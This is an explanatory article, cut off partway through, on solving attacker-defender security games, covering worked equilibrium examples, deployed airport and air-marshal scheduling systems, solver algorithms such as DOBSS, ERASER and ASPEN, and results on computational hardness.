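# Solving attacker-defender security games with imperfect information, and how solver runtime scales

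## Security games and what it means to solve one

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender, who has more *targets* to protect than *resources* to send, and an attacker, who chooses which target to strike. The targets might be an airport's terminals, the roads leading into it, or one day's flights. Resources are whatever the defender can send to a target, such as a police checkpoint, a dog team or an air marshal. Researchers analyze these games using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Computer scientist Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California did much of the applied work.

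In the simplest version, the attacker strikes one target, and each target has four payoffs: one to each side if it is guarded, and one to each side if it is not. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, gives the example of a target where the defender gets 5 and the attacker −10 if a guard is present, while the defender gets −20 and the attacker 30 if no guard is present. The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded, so if an attack on Terminal 1 succeeds, the defender's loss is the same whether the guard was in Terminal 2 or Terminal 3.

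### Why a predictable guard fails

When there are too few guards to cover every target, security depends heavily on whether attackers can work out, by watching, which targets are unguarded. Before 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport moved their road checkpoints around in a cycle, with some random changes. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, found that the old schedules still never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running, so anyone who saw a checkpoint on Monday knew that road would have none on Tuesday.

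They then simulated an attacker who watches a single checkpoint move among five roads for up to 100 days and looks for patterns in the sequence. The defender did worse with a strict cycle, or with a random schedule that only banned repeats, than with the probabilities that game theory recommends. The comparison is slightly muddled because the two losing schedules were predictable and also treated all five roads as equally valuable.

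Choosing targets uniformly at random removes every pattern, but it sends guards to places that few attackers would bother with. In simulations on the airport's dog-patrol games, the same researchers compared a uniform random schedule using six dog teams with a game-theoretic schedule using three. The defender's average payoff was −1.47 with the uniform schedule and 1.11 with the game-theoretic one. With equal numbers of teams, the game-theoretic schedule would be guaranteed to do at least as well, because it is optimal against the simulated attacker, but that guarantee does not extend to having half as many teams.

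Officers also can't just improvise. Pita, Jain and colleagues note in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that psychologists find people are bad at producing random sequences. The defender therefore has to randomise using calculated probabilities that take the targets' values into account.

### Two targets and one guard

Suppose two targets are worth 100 and 50, and the defender has one guard. If the attacker picks the guarded target, the attack fails and both sides get nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. This is a *zero-sum game* because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so one number per outcome is enough to describe both sides' payoffs. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* uses the same payoff rule for attackers who cross a city's road network.

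| Defender's loss | Attacker strikes the 100 target | Attacker strikes the 50 target |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the 100 target | 0 | 50 |
| Guard at the 50 target | 100 | 0 |

A defender who always posts the guard at the 100 target loses 50 to an attacker who knows it, and one who always guards the 50 target loses 100. The defender can improve on both with a *mixed strategy*, which picks among actions with stated probabilities. Let p be the probability that the guard is at the 100 target. The defender's expected loss is 100(1 − p) from an attack on the 100 target and 50p from an attack on the 50 target, since the 50 target is unguarded with probability p. The attacker's *best response*, the strategy that does best against a given opponent's strategy, is to strike wherever the expected loss is larger.

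| p | Expected loss at the 100 target | Expected loss at the 50 target | Loss to a best-responding attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Raising p lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal. Setting 100(1 − p) = 50p gives p = 2/3, and the defender then loses 33.3 in expectation whichever target the attacker picks. Protecting the valuable target more than this also raises the worst-case loss, because the attacker switches to the other target. At p = 0.8 the expected loss is 40, the same as at p = 0.6.

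The defender can therefore guarantee an average loss of no more than 33.3, and the attacker can guarantee an average gain of the same amount. Let q be the probability that the attacker strikes the 100 target. If the guard is there, the attacker expects 50(1 − q); if the guard is at the 50 target, the attacker expects 100q. These are equal at q = 1/3, where both are 33.3. The attacker should therefore strike the less valuable target two times in three, which makes sense given that the guard spends two nights in three at the other.

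Both guarantees equal 33.3, which is the *value* of the game. The strategies p = 2/3 and q = 1/3 form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also the best one to commit to when the attacker learns the probabilities beforehand (the Stackelberg equilibrium), but this need not hold in other games. Here, an attacker who knows that p is 2/3 but not where the guard is tonight still expects only 33.3.

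Solvers of large games seldom reach an exact equilibrium, so their users need a way to express how close they came. If the defender plays p = 0.6, the attacker does best by always striking the 100 target, which yields 40. The defender's strategy is therefore 40 − 33.3 = 6.7 short of optimal, a fifth of the game's value. An *ε-equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than some number ε (epsilon) by changing alone. If the defender plays p = 0.6 and the attacker plays q = 1/3, the attacker could gain 6.7 by switching and the defender could gain nothing, so the pair is a 6.7-equilibrium. If the attacker instead always strikes the 100 target, the attacker has nothing to gain, but the defender could save 40 by always guarding that target. Because ε depends on both strategies, it rises from 6.7 to 40 even though the defender's strategy is unchanged.

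### The same example as a linear programme

Finding where two lines cross is easy by hand. For more targets the usual move is to write the problem as a *linear programme*, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, because fast general-purpose software exists for those. The trick is an extra variable v, which stands for the defender's loss in the worst case:

```
minimise    v
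subject to  100(1 − p) ≤ v
            50p ≤ v
            0 ≤ p ≤ 1
```

Under these constraints neither attack causes an expected loss greater than v, and the smallest v that satisfies them is 33.3, at p = 2/3. The attacker's corresponding programme maximises w subject to 50(1 − q) ≥ w and 100q ≥ w, with q between 0 and 1. Its optimum is also 33.3. Strong duality, a theorem about linear programmes, guarantees that the two optima are always equal.

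This is useful in practice because any strategy for either side gives a bound on the value, even when the value is unknown. The defender's p = 0.6 shows that the value is at most 40. An attacker strategy of q = 0.3 guarantees 30, so the value is at least 30.

Adding a third target worth 10 gives the programme one more probability and one more constraint but doesn't change the answer. The guard still splits the time 2/3 to 1/3 and never visits the new target, because an attack there brings in at most 10. A defender who set the probabilities in proportion to the values would send the guard there one night in sixteen, and would lose 37.5 on average to an attacker who strikes the 100 target. The proportional rule happens to be right with just two targets, which can make it look more reliable than it is. Ordóñez and colleagues object more generally that weighting by value ignores an attacker who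 adapts to the defence.

With several guards, the most direct version of the programme has one constraint for every target and one probability for every way of placing all the guards. The number of constraints stays small, but the number of placements becomes large.

Real cases are often not zero-sum either. Pita and colleagues note that at the airport even a captured attacker may benefit from the publicity. Each side then needs its own payoff table, and it starts to matter whether the attacker learns the defender's probabilities before choosing.

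### What a player may not know

The two-target example already involves one kind of ignorance, because the attacker and the guard choose at the same time and neither knows which target the other has chosen. Randomising deals with this, and a single table can represent the whole game.

The defender may also not know who the attacker is. Pita and colleagues report that the airport police worried about well-financed terrorists as well as amateurs, smugglers and ordinary criminals, who want different things and can do different amounts of damage. The model gives each *type* of attacker its own payoffs and its own probability, say 20% for the professional and 80% for the amateur. The attacker knows its own type, but the police know only the probabilities. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game.

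Adding types makes a game harder to solve. Writing such a game as a single table takes one column for each joint plan covering all the types, so n types with k options each give kⁿ columns. Four types choosing among eight terminals give 4,096 columns, compared with eight for one type. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe note in *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games* that finding the defender's best strategy to commit to is NP-hard when there are many types. This means that no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For games without commitment, Conitzer (2026) poses in *Open problem* the unsettled question of whether an algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of simple Bayesian security games in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. The question goes back to a research programme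 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in autumn 2015.

A player may also not know what the opponent has already done. Suppose the game over the two targets lasts many nights, and a break-in takes two nights to finish. On the second night the defender doesn't know whether or where a break-in is under way, but still has to post the guard somewhere. In a *patrolling* game, a guard moves from target to target while the attacker chooses when to start an attack that takes time to complete. In an *intrusion* game, the attacker works through a computer network machine by machine, while the defender sees at most occasional alerts. In a *pursuit* game, one or more pursuers hunt an evader across a map without seeing where the evader is.

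When past actions are hidden, one set of probabilities is no longer enough for a strategy, because a player needs an instruction for every sequence of events they might have observed so far. If a guard chooses between two targets each night for ten nights, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible itineraries, and an attacker who watches the guard may have to decide whether to strike after any of 1,023 different histories. A defender who cannot see the attacker must instead work with a *belief*, a probability for each thing the attacker may have done.

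Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe also study what they call patrolling constraints, but in their model the defender draws a complete tour of limited length in advance and the attacker picks one target, so neither side has to reason about the other's hidden earlier moves. Runtimes for that problem can't be used to estimate the runtime of a patrolling game in which an attack may already be in progress.

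### The deployed systems

Security agencies have used solvers of this kind since 2007. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) began choosing checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport in August of that year, and routes for the dog teams in November. In October 2009 the US Federal Air Marshal Service put IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) into limited use for international flights. The US Coast Guard began using PROTECT to plan port patrols in April 2011, first in Boston.

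ARMOR solves a game and then draws a schedule from the resulting mixed strategy. In an illustration by Pita and colleagues, the police have two checkpoints for three places, A, B and C, of which C matters least. The solver might assign 70% probability to the pair A and B and 15% to each of the other pairs, and the officers receive one draw per time slot. Officers can override the draw, but doing so often changes the probabilities and loses the guarantee of optimality, so ARMOR warns them when they force an unlikely placement or forbid a likely one.

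It is hard to tell whether any of this made the airport safer. Jain, Tsai and colleagues report that checkpoints found 4 drug offences in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but they warn against reading much into the increase because the number of checkpoints varied over the period. They did not run a long controlled trial because they thought attackers would react to it.

Tambe said in Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) that all the applications were still in use, with PROTECT running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, and that ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company of his former students. This is weak evidence because he was describing his own software, but there is an official source for IRIS. In *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, officials of the service said they used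 IRIS to randomise their international coverage. Neither statement shows whether the agencies still use the systems a decade later.

Runtime mattered to these agencies because they had to solve games repeatedly. ARMOR builds a new game for every time slot, with payoffs that depend on the day's passenger numbers, and an officer who adds a constraint may want a new schedule immediately. The airport's largest game, for the dog teams, had 784 placements for the police and 8 terminals for each type of attacker, and the police wanted at least four types. Pita and colleagues tried an older method that had to combine the types into one table, and it could handle at most two types within the 20-minute cut-off. DOBSS, the solver in ARMOR, solved the game with all four types in under 80 seconds.

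The air marshals' problem was much larger. When Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues described it in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (2009), US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and more than 2,000 international flights a day. The dog teams at Los Angeles had roughly 800 possible placements, but even 10 guards and 100 targets allow 1.7 × 10¹³. A computer listing a billion of these every second would need nearly five hours just to write down the rows of the table. Jain, Tsai and colleagues later solved realistic air-marshal games, with thousands of flights and hundreds of marshals, in under 15 minutes by describing the defender's strategy as the probability that each flight has a marshal aboard, without listing the placements.

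## Solving one-shot security games

In a one-shot game the defender places the guards once and the attacker strikes once. The defender has to choose which equilibrium to compute before picking a solver. This choice made no difference in the zero-sum game with targets worth 100 and 50. In other games it can change the defender's payoff, and it also changes how hard the computation is.

### Nash and strong Stackelberg equilibrium

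Write x for the defender's mixed strategy, y for the attacker's, and u_d(x, y) and u_a(x, y) for the two expected payoffs. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

```
u_d(x*, y*) ≥ u_d(x, y*)   for every x
u_a(x*, y*) ≥ u_a(x*, y)   for every y
```

Each side treats the other's strategy as fixed. In a Stackelberg game the defender commits to x first, and the attacker learns x before choosing a target. Let BR(x) be the set of targets that give the attacker the highest expected payoff against x. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* the defender picks the x that maximises

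```
max { u_d(x, t) : t in BR(x) }
```

and the attacker strikes the target t that attains this maximum. The word "strong" refers to the rule for ties, which go the defender's way. The attacker's reply can always be a single target, because a randomised best response only mixes targets that are best responses already, and at least one of them is as good for the defender as the mixture.

Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe present a small game in which the two concepts give different payoffs. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

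| | Attacker strikes target 1 | Attacker strikes target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 5, −5 | −1, 3 |
| Guard at target 2 | −6, 3 | 1, −5 |

Let p be the probability that the guard is at target 1. The attacker expects −5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 8p from target 1 and 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5 from target 2. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2. The defender expects 11p − 6 if the attacker chooses target 1 and 1 − 2p if the attacker chooses target 2.

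If the defender commits to p below 1/2, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender gets less than −0.5. If p is above 1/2, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets 1 − 2p, which is below 0. At exactly 1/2 the attacker is indifferent, the tie goes to target 2, and the defender gets 0. So the best commitment is to cover each target half the time.

Suppose the two sides move simultaneously. If the attacker always struck target 2, the defender would always guard it, and then the attacker would rather strike target 1. The attacker therefore has to mix so that the defender is indifferent between guarding the two targets. Let q be the probability of a strike at target 1. Guarding target 1 gives the defender 5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1, and guarding target 2 gives −6q + (1 − q) = 1 − 7q. These are equal at q = 2/13, where both are −1/13. The attacker mixes only when indifferent, so p is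 again 1/2.

The defender plays the same strategy in both equilibria. The difference of 1/13 arises because the attacker in the Nash equilibrium sometimes strikes the target where the defender does worse.

The defender can get as close to 0 as desired without assuming that an indifferent attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. At p = 0.51, for example, the attacker strictly prefers target 2 and the defender gets −0.02, and this loss shrinks as p approaches 1/2. If ties go against the defender, there is no best p, because p = 1/2 yields −0.5 while values slightly above 1/2 yield payoffs that approach 0 without reaching it. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues adopt the strong version, in which ties favour the defender, partly because it always exists.

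Commitment can be worth far more than 1/13 in games without this structure. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives a two-by-two game with a single Nash equilibrium, in which the leader gets 2. The leader's second action is worse than the first whatever the follower does, so the leader never plays it in equilibrium. But committing to play it half the time changes the follower's best response and raises the leader's payoff to 3.5.

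### When one strategy serves for both

A defender often doesn't know whether attackers have been watching. Surveillance takes time, and some officers work undercover. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows when the same probabilities are right in either case.

In a security game with one attacker type and one attack, where a guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best possible payoff. This is surprising because the game need not be zero-sum, yet finding these strategies doesn't require the defender's own payoffs. The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. The resulting zero-sum game has the same equilibrium strategies for the defender. The attacker's strategies can be converted back to the original game by multiplying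 the probability of striking each target by the attacker's loss from a guard there, dividing by the defender's gain, and normalising.

For example, in the zero-sum copy of the two-target game, the attacker strikes each target with probability 1/2. A guard lowers the attacker's payoff by 8 at either target, and raises the defender's by 11 at target 1 and by 2 at target 2. Dividing 1/2 by 11 and by 2 gives weights in the ratio 2 to 11, so in the original game the attacker strikes target 1 with probability 2/13, as before.

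It follows that the defender can find a Nash strategy by solving a zero-sum game, which takes one linear programme, and that the equilibria are *interchangeable*. If each side plays its part of a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium, so the defender can't pick the wrong one.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues need a further condition to show that the best commitment is also a Nash strategy. A guard may cover several targets at once, as when an air marshal flies out on one flight and back on another. The set of targets that a guard covers together is a *schedule*, and any guard who can cover a schedule must also be able to cover any part of it. The Los Angeles airport games meet this condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place, but the air marshals' games don't, because a marshal has to fly the whole schedule.

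When the condition fails, the answers with and without commitment can be far apart. In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender gets 10 if the attacker strikes target 1 while it is covered and 9 if it is uncovered. For target 2, the payoffs are −2 and −3. The attacker never strikes targets 3 and 4. With commitment, the defender assigns the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time, which leaves target 1 just attractive enough to draw the attack, and gets 9.5. Without commitment, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody attacks, so the guard stays with targets 1 and 2, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. Such games seem to be rare. In their experiments on random games without the condition, the best commitment was almost always a Nash strategy.

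An attacker who can strike several targets at once is a more serious problem. Their example has one very sensitive target, where the defender loses 10 from a strike if the target is guarded and 11 if not, and two ordinary targets, where the loss is 0 or 3. The defender has one guard and the attacker makes two strikes. With commitment, the defender guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, just enough to divert both strikes to the ordinary targets, and expects to lose 5. With simultaneous moves, guarding the sensitive target can't deter a strike and reduces the loss from one by only 1. The defender therefore never guards it in the only Nash strategy, and expects to lose 12.5.

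The defender needs the attacker's payoffs to compute the best Stackelberg commitment, but the attacker only needs to have seen the defender's probabilities. To reach a Nash equilibrium, the attacker also has to know the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues consider much harder to justify. This may be why the deployed systems all compute Stackelberg strategies.

### One linear programme per target

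The Stackelberg definition has a maximisation inside a maximisation, so it isn't itself a linear programme. The standard method, which Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006, solves one linear programme for each target the attacker might choose. The programme for target t finds the defender's best mixed strategy among those against which attacking t is a best response. The solver then keeps the solution with the highest defender payoff.

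The two-target game needs two programmes:

```
Target 1:  maximise 11p − 6   subject to  3 − 8p ≥ 8p − 5,  0 ≤ p ≤ 1
Target 2:  maximise 1 − 2p    subject to  8p − 5 ≥ 3 − 8p,  0 ≤ p ≤ 1
```

The constraint in the first reduces to p ≤ 1/2, so its optimum is −0.5. The constraint in the second reduces to p ≥ 1/2, so its optimum is 0. The second optimum is higher, so the best commitment is p = 1/2.

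With n targets there are n programmes, each with a probability for every way of placing all the guards. There are 6,435 ways to place eight identical guards on 15 targets, and this is a small game, of a size that Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe used to study which games are hardest to solve. Each solver below avoids part of the growth in the number of placements as games get larger.

### Several attacker types: DOBSS

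With several attacker types, each guess must include a target for every type. For the airport's dog-patrol game, with four types and eight terminals, the method would have to solve a linear programme with 784 placement probabilities for each of the 4,096 joint plans.

DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) puts all the guesses into one optimisation problem. Pita, Jain and colleagues set out this problem in two steps in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. Let x_i be the probability of placement i, let p_l be the probability of attacker type l, and let q_lj be 1 if type l strikes target j and 0 otherwise. R_l is the defender's payoff table against type l, C_l is type l's own payoff table, and M is a very large number.

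```
maximise    Σ_l Σ_i Σ_j  p_l · R_l(i,j) · x_i · q_lj
subject to  Σ_i x_i = 1,   x_i ≥ 0
            Σ_j q_lj = 1,  q_lj is 0 or 1                   for each type l
            0 ≤ k_l − Σ_i C_l(i,j) · x_i ≤ (1 − q_lj) · M   for each type l and target j
```

The last line forces every type to choose a best response. Its left half makes k_l at least as large as the payoff type l could get from any target. Its right half requires the payoff from target j to be at least k_l when q_lj = 1, and has no effect when q_lj = 0 because M is large.

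The objective still multiplies two unknowns, x_i and q_lj. In the second step, DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable z_lij. Each type picks exactly one target, so the z values for type l equal the defender's probabilities at that target and zero elsewhere. An extra constraint makes these probabilities the same for all types, because the defender can't tell which type of attacker it faces. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard commercial software can solve.

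The types don't affect one another, so once x is fixed, each type's best target can be found separately and no table of joint plans is needed. For the dog-patrol game, the joint table would have 784 × 4,096 entries, or about 3.2 million, for each side. DOBSS needs 784 × 8 × 4 = 25,088 variables z and 32 yes-or-no variables q. The 4,096 combinations remain as the possible settings of q, but the software searches through them by *branch and bound*. It fixes some of the yes-or-no variables, computes an upper limit on what any completion could achieve, and drops the whole group if it has already found a better solution. In the worst case it may still have to look at nearly all of them.

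### Coverage in place of placements: ERASER

DOBSS does not reduce the number of placements, so the game with 15 targets and eight guards would need 6,435 × 15 × 2 = 193,050 variables z for only two types. ERASER, an algorithm by Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, removes the placements from the problem.

Under the payoff rule for security games, two mixed strategies that guard every target with the same probability are worth the same to both sides, however differently they combine the guards. ERASER keeps one *coverage probability* c_t for each target t. If U_d(t, c) is the defender's expected payoff from an attack on t, it equals c_t times the payoff with a guard plus (1 − c_t) times the payoff without, and U_a(t, c) works the same way for the attacker. With m guards and one attacker type the programme is

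```
maximise    d
subject to  Σ_t c_t ≤ m,   0 ≤ c_t ≤ 1
            Σ_t a_t = 1,   a_t is 0 or 1
            d − U_d(t, c) ≤ (1 − a_t) · M          for each target t
            0 ≤ k − U_a(t, c) ≤ (1 − a_t) · M      for each target t
```

Here a_t marks the attacked target. The constraints on k make attacking that target a best response, as in DOBSS, and the constraint on d ties the defender's payoff to it. The program now has 15 probabilities instead of 6,435.

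The defender must convert the coverage probabilities into probabilities of specific guard placements. This is always possible when the guards are identical and each can protect any target. Suppose two guards protect targets A, B and C with coverage 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Each placement leaves one target unguarded, so A should be unguarded with probability 0.1, B with 0.3 and C with 0.6. The defender therefore guards B and C with probability 0.1, A and C with 0.3, and A and B with 0.6.

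Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr extended this to guards who differ in where they can go. Their variables are the probabilities that each guard covers each target, arranged in a table whose rows and columns sum to at most 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any such table is a weighted average of tables containing only zeros and ones, each of which is an actual placement of guards. A fast algorithm finds the weights. With one attacker type, the yes-or-no variables are unnecessary because solving one linear programme per target is enough, so the whole computation takes polynomial time.

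### Guards with tours: ASPEN

The conversion can fail when each guard covers several targets. ERASER-C, a version of ERASER for air marshals, handles tours of one outbound flight and one return, but not longer tours. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, by Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, gives an example with five flights and three marshals. The possible tours are flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1, and no flight may carry two marshals. Only two marshals can fly at once, since any third tour would overlap one of theirs, so at least one flight is always uncovered. ERASER-C nevertheless returns a coverage of 1 for all five flights. The true optimum leaves each flight uncovered with probability 0.2. The defender gets 1 for an attack on a covered flight and −5 for an attack on an uncovered one, so the true value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, while ERASER-C returns a value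 of 1.

A correct solver has to work with *joint schedules*, which assign a tour to every marshal at once. With 100 flights, tours of three flights and ten marshals, there can be 100,000 tours and about 3 × 10⁴³ joint schedules. ASPEN (Accelerated SPars ENgine) uses a method called *branch and price*, which generates joint schedules only as it needs them. For each guess about which flight the attacker strikes, it proceeds as follows:

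1. Solve the linear programme using only a handful of joint schedules.
2. Read off the dual variables of that solution, which measure how much the defender's payoff would change if each constraint were slightly relaxed. From these, compute how much extra coverage of each flight would be worth.
3. Find the joint schedule with the greatest total worth. If adding it would not raise the payoff, stop, because the current solution is optimal for this guess. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

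ASPEN treats step 3 as a network-flow problem, because there are too many joint schedules to check one by one. Marshals flow from a source to a sink, with one path for each tour, and the cost of each link depends on the value of the flight it represents. The minimum-cost flow gives the best joint schedule, and fast algorithms can find it.

In the five-flight example, suppose the solver starts with only the joint schedule that covers flights 1 to 4, under the guess that the attacker strikes flight 5. The defender gets −5. Adding a joint schedule that leaves out flight 4 allows an even mixture of the two, which raises the payoff to −2. If each later round adds a schedule that leaves out a different flight, the payoff rises to −1, then −0.5, then −0.2, where no further schedule helps. Five joint schedules are enough here, and the hope is that large games will also need only a tiny fraction of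 their 10⁴³ joint schedules.

To avoid repeating this for every flight, ASPEN first solves an easier game that ignores most of the scheduling constraints, which gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff for each attacked flight. It then tries the flights from highest to lowest bound, and stops once the best solution so far matches or beats the next bound. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues found that the usual bound, from letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, worked poorly on these games. ASPEN's bound can also be loose. In the five-flight example, it is 1 for every flight while the true value is −0.2, so ASPEN would have to try all five.

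IRIS, the air marshals' system, ran ERASER-C at first. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe wrote in 2012 that it used ASPEN.

### Which of these problems are hard

How hard a security game is to solve depends on how its size is measured. If the payoff table is written out in full, solving one linear programme per attacker action finds a best commitment for the defender in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PPAD-complete problem. In zero-sum games, however, one linear programme finds a Nash equilibrium in which the defender's strategy is also a best commitment.

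A security game's payoff table is exponentially larger than its description, which lists the targets, guards, schedules and payoffs. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the table may therefore be useless, so runtime should be measured against the size of the description. By this measure, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr determined the complexity of the main cases of finding the defender's best commitment against one attacker type making one strike. They assumed that any part of a schedule is also a schedule.

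| | One target per guard | Pairs of targets, outbound with return | Any pairs of targets | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical guards | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Guards with different options | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The air marshals' simplest trips, one flight out and one back, fall in the second column. Marshals start from different cities, which puts them in the bottom row, so the problem is NP-hard even for these trips.

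The proof for schedules of three targets shows why. It starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of a given collection of triples cover every element of a set exactly once. Each element becomes a target, each triple becomes a schedule, and the defender gets a third as many guards as there are targets. The defender can then guard every target with certainty only if an exact cover exists. The difficulty comes from the scheduling rather than the attacker's incentives, and the argument also works in zero-sum games, so finding the defender's Nash strategy is NP-hard in these cases as well.

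Coverage probabilities also fail when guards are identical and schedules are arbitrary pairs of targets. Suppose six targets form two triangles, each side of a triangle is a schedule, and there are three guards. Using each side half the time would give every target a coverage of 1, but three guards can cover at most five of the six targets at once. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr get around this as ASPEN does, by working on the dual programme, which has few variables and exponentially many constraints, and looking for the constraint that the current solution violates most. This means finding the most valuable set of targets the guards can cover at once, a variant of a matching problem with a known fast algorithm. Wang and Shroff (2017) later generalised this connection in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, proving that each security game is equivalent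 to a combinatorial optimisation problem over the defender's placements.

The strategic side of the problem becomes hard again when the attacker has several types or several strikes. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) shows that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard, even when every guard covers one target and every type makes one strike. It stays hard when all the payoff numbers are small. The proof encodes a logical formula as a security game. Each variable gets one target for "true" and one for "false", and there are as many guards as variables. The attacker types' payoffs reward the defender for guarding exactly one target of each pair with certainty, and penalize any choice that makes part of the formula false. A best commitment therefore reveals whether the formula can be satisfied.

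A similar split appears when a single attacker type can make several strikes. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium and proves that finding the best commitment is NP-hard. In games written out as payoff tables, the best commitment is the easier of the two to compute. An intuitive reason for the difference is that a committing defender has to consider the many combinations of targets that each type or strike might move to when coverage changes. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender takes the attacks as given and only has to put guards where they do the most good.

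### Conitzer's open problem

The remaining open question is whether an algorithm can always find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time when there are several attacker types. In the game, which Conitzer described in October 2026, each guard can cover any one target, and a guard never hurts the defender or helps the attacker. Each attacker type has its own payoffs and attacks one target, while the defender's payoffs are the same whichever type attacks. In a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, every type plays a best response to the defender, and the defender plays a best response to the types' attacks, weighted by their probabilities.

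With one attacker type, the answer is yes, using the zero-sum copy. This method fails with several types because each type needs its own rescaling, and the rescaled attack probabilities no longer add up to the types' probabilities of occurring.

Conitzer lists three known results: finding the best commitment is NP-hard, a polynomial algorithm exists for one attacker type with several strikes, and an algorithm for the problem itself seems fast but hasn't been proven so. Li and colleagues describe this last algorithm, which starts with no guards, so that every type strikes its favourite target, and gradually adds coverage while keeping the strategies in equilibrium. When it can't add more coverage without breaking the equilibrium, it uses network-flow methods to shift attackers among targets they like equally well.

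Each round takes polynomial time, but the proven limit on the number of rounds is exponential. For ten types and ten targets, it contains the factor 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. On random games with equal numbers of types and targets, the number of rounds grew roughly linearly and the time per round roughly cubically, so total time grew with about the fourth power of the size. The tests used 20 random games of each size, which is decent evidence about typical games but little evidence about the worst case. The problem is also provably at least as hard as a standard minimum-cost matching problem, so a linear-time algorithm is unlikely.

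Conitzer's last partial result is that interchangeability appears to hold in *generic* games, meaning those without exact numerical coincidences. For this, the note cites a 2026 manuscript whose listed author is the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues had stated interchangeability as a theorem for all games in a class that includes these. A three-target example shows that the restriction to generic games is necessary. The defender has one guard and loses 1 if the attacker strikes an unguarded target and 0 otherwise. Three attacker types are equally likely, and the table gives each type's payoff without a guard and then with one.

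| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4, −2 | 3, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Type 2 | 3, 1 | 4, −2 | −1, −2 |
| Type 3 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 2, 1 |

If the coverage of A, B and C is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, type 1 strikes A, type 2 strikes B and type 3 strikes C. If it is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, types 1 and 2 swap targets. In both cases each target is struck a third of the time, so the defender is indifferent about where the guard goes, and both are equilibria. But the first coverage combined with the second set of attacks is not an equilibrium, because type 1 gets 2.8 from striking B and would get 3.4 from striking A. Both original equilibria disappear if the types are not exactly equally likely.

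As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an answer to the main question.

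## When the defender cannot see the attacker

A defender in a one-shot game has no evidence to interpret, but a defender in a game that lasts many nights has to act on clues such as an alarm. What a clue means depends on how attackers behave.

### The one-sided game

Researchers usually model this situation as a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*, or one-sided POSG. It consists of:

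- a finite set S of states, such as "no attack" or "attack under way at target 2"
- finite sets of actions, A₁ for the defender and A₂ for the attacker
- a finite set O of observations that the defender may receive
- transition probabilities T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the chance that the game moves to state s′ and produces observation o when the two sides choose a₁ and a₂ in state s
- a reward R(s, a₁, a₂) for the defender, with the attacker getting the negative of it
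- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies each later step's reward
- an initial belief, which is a probability distribution over the starting states

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 100 that comes 20 steps from now counts as about 36. Each stage of the game runs as follows:

1. The attacker sees the current state s. The defender does not.
2. Both sides choose an action at the same time, so the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing in this stage.
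3. The game moves to s′ and produces o.
4. The defender learns only o. The attacker learns o, s′ and the defender's action.

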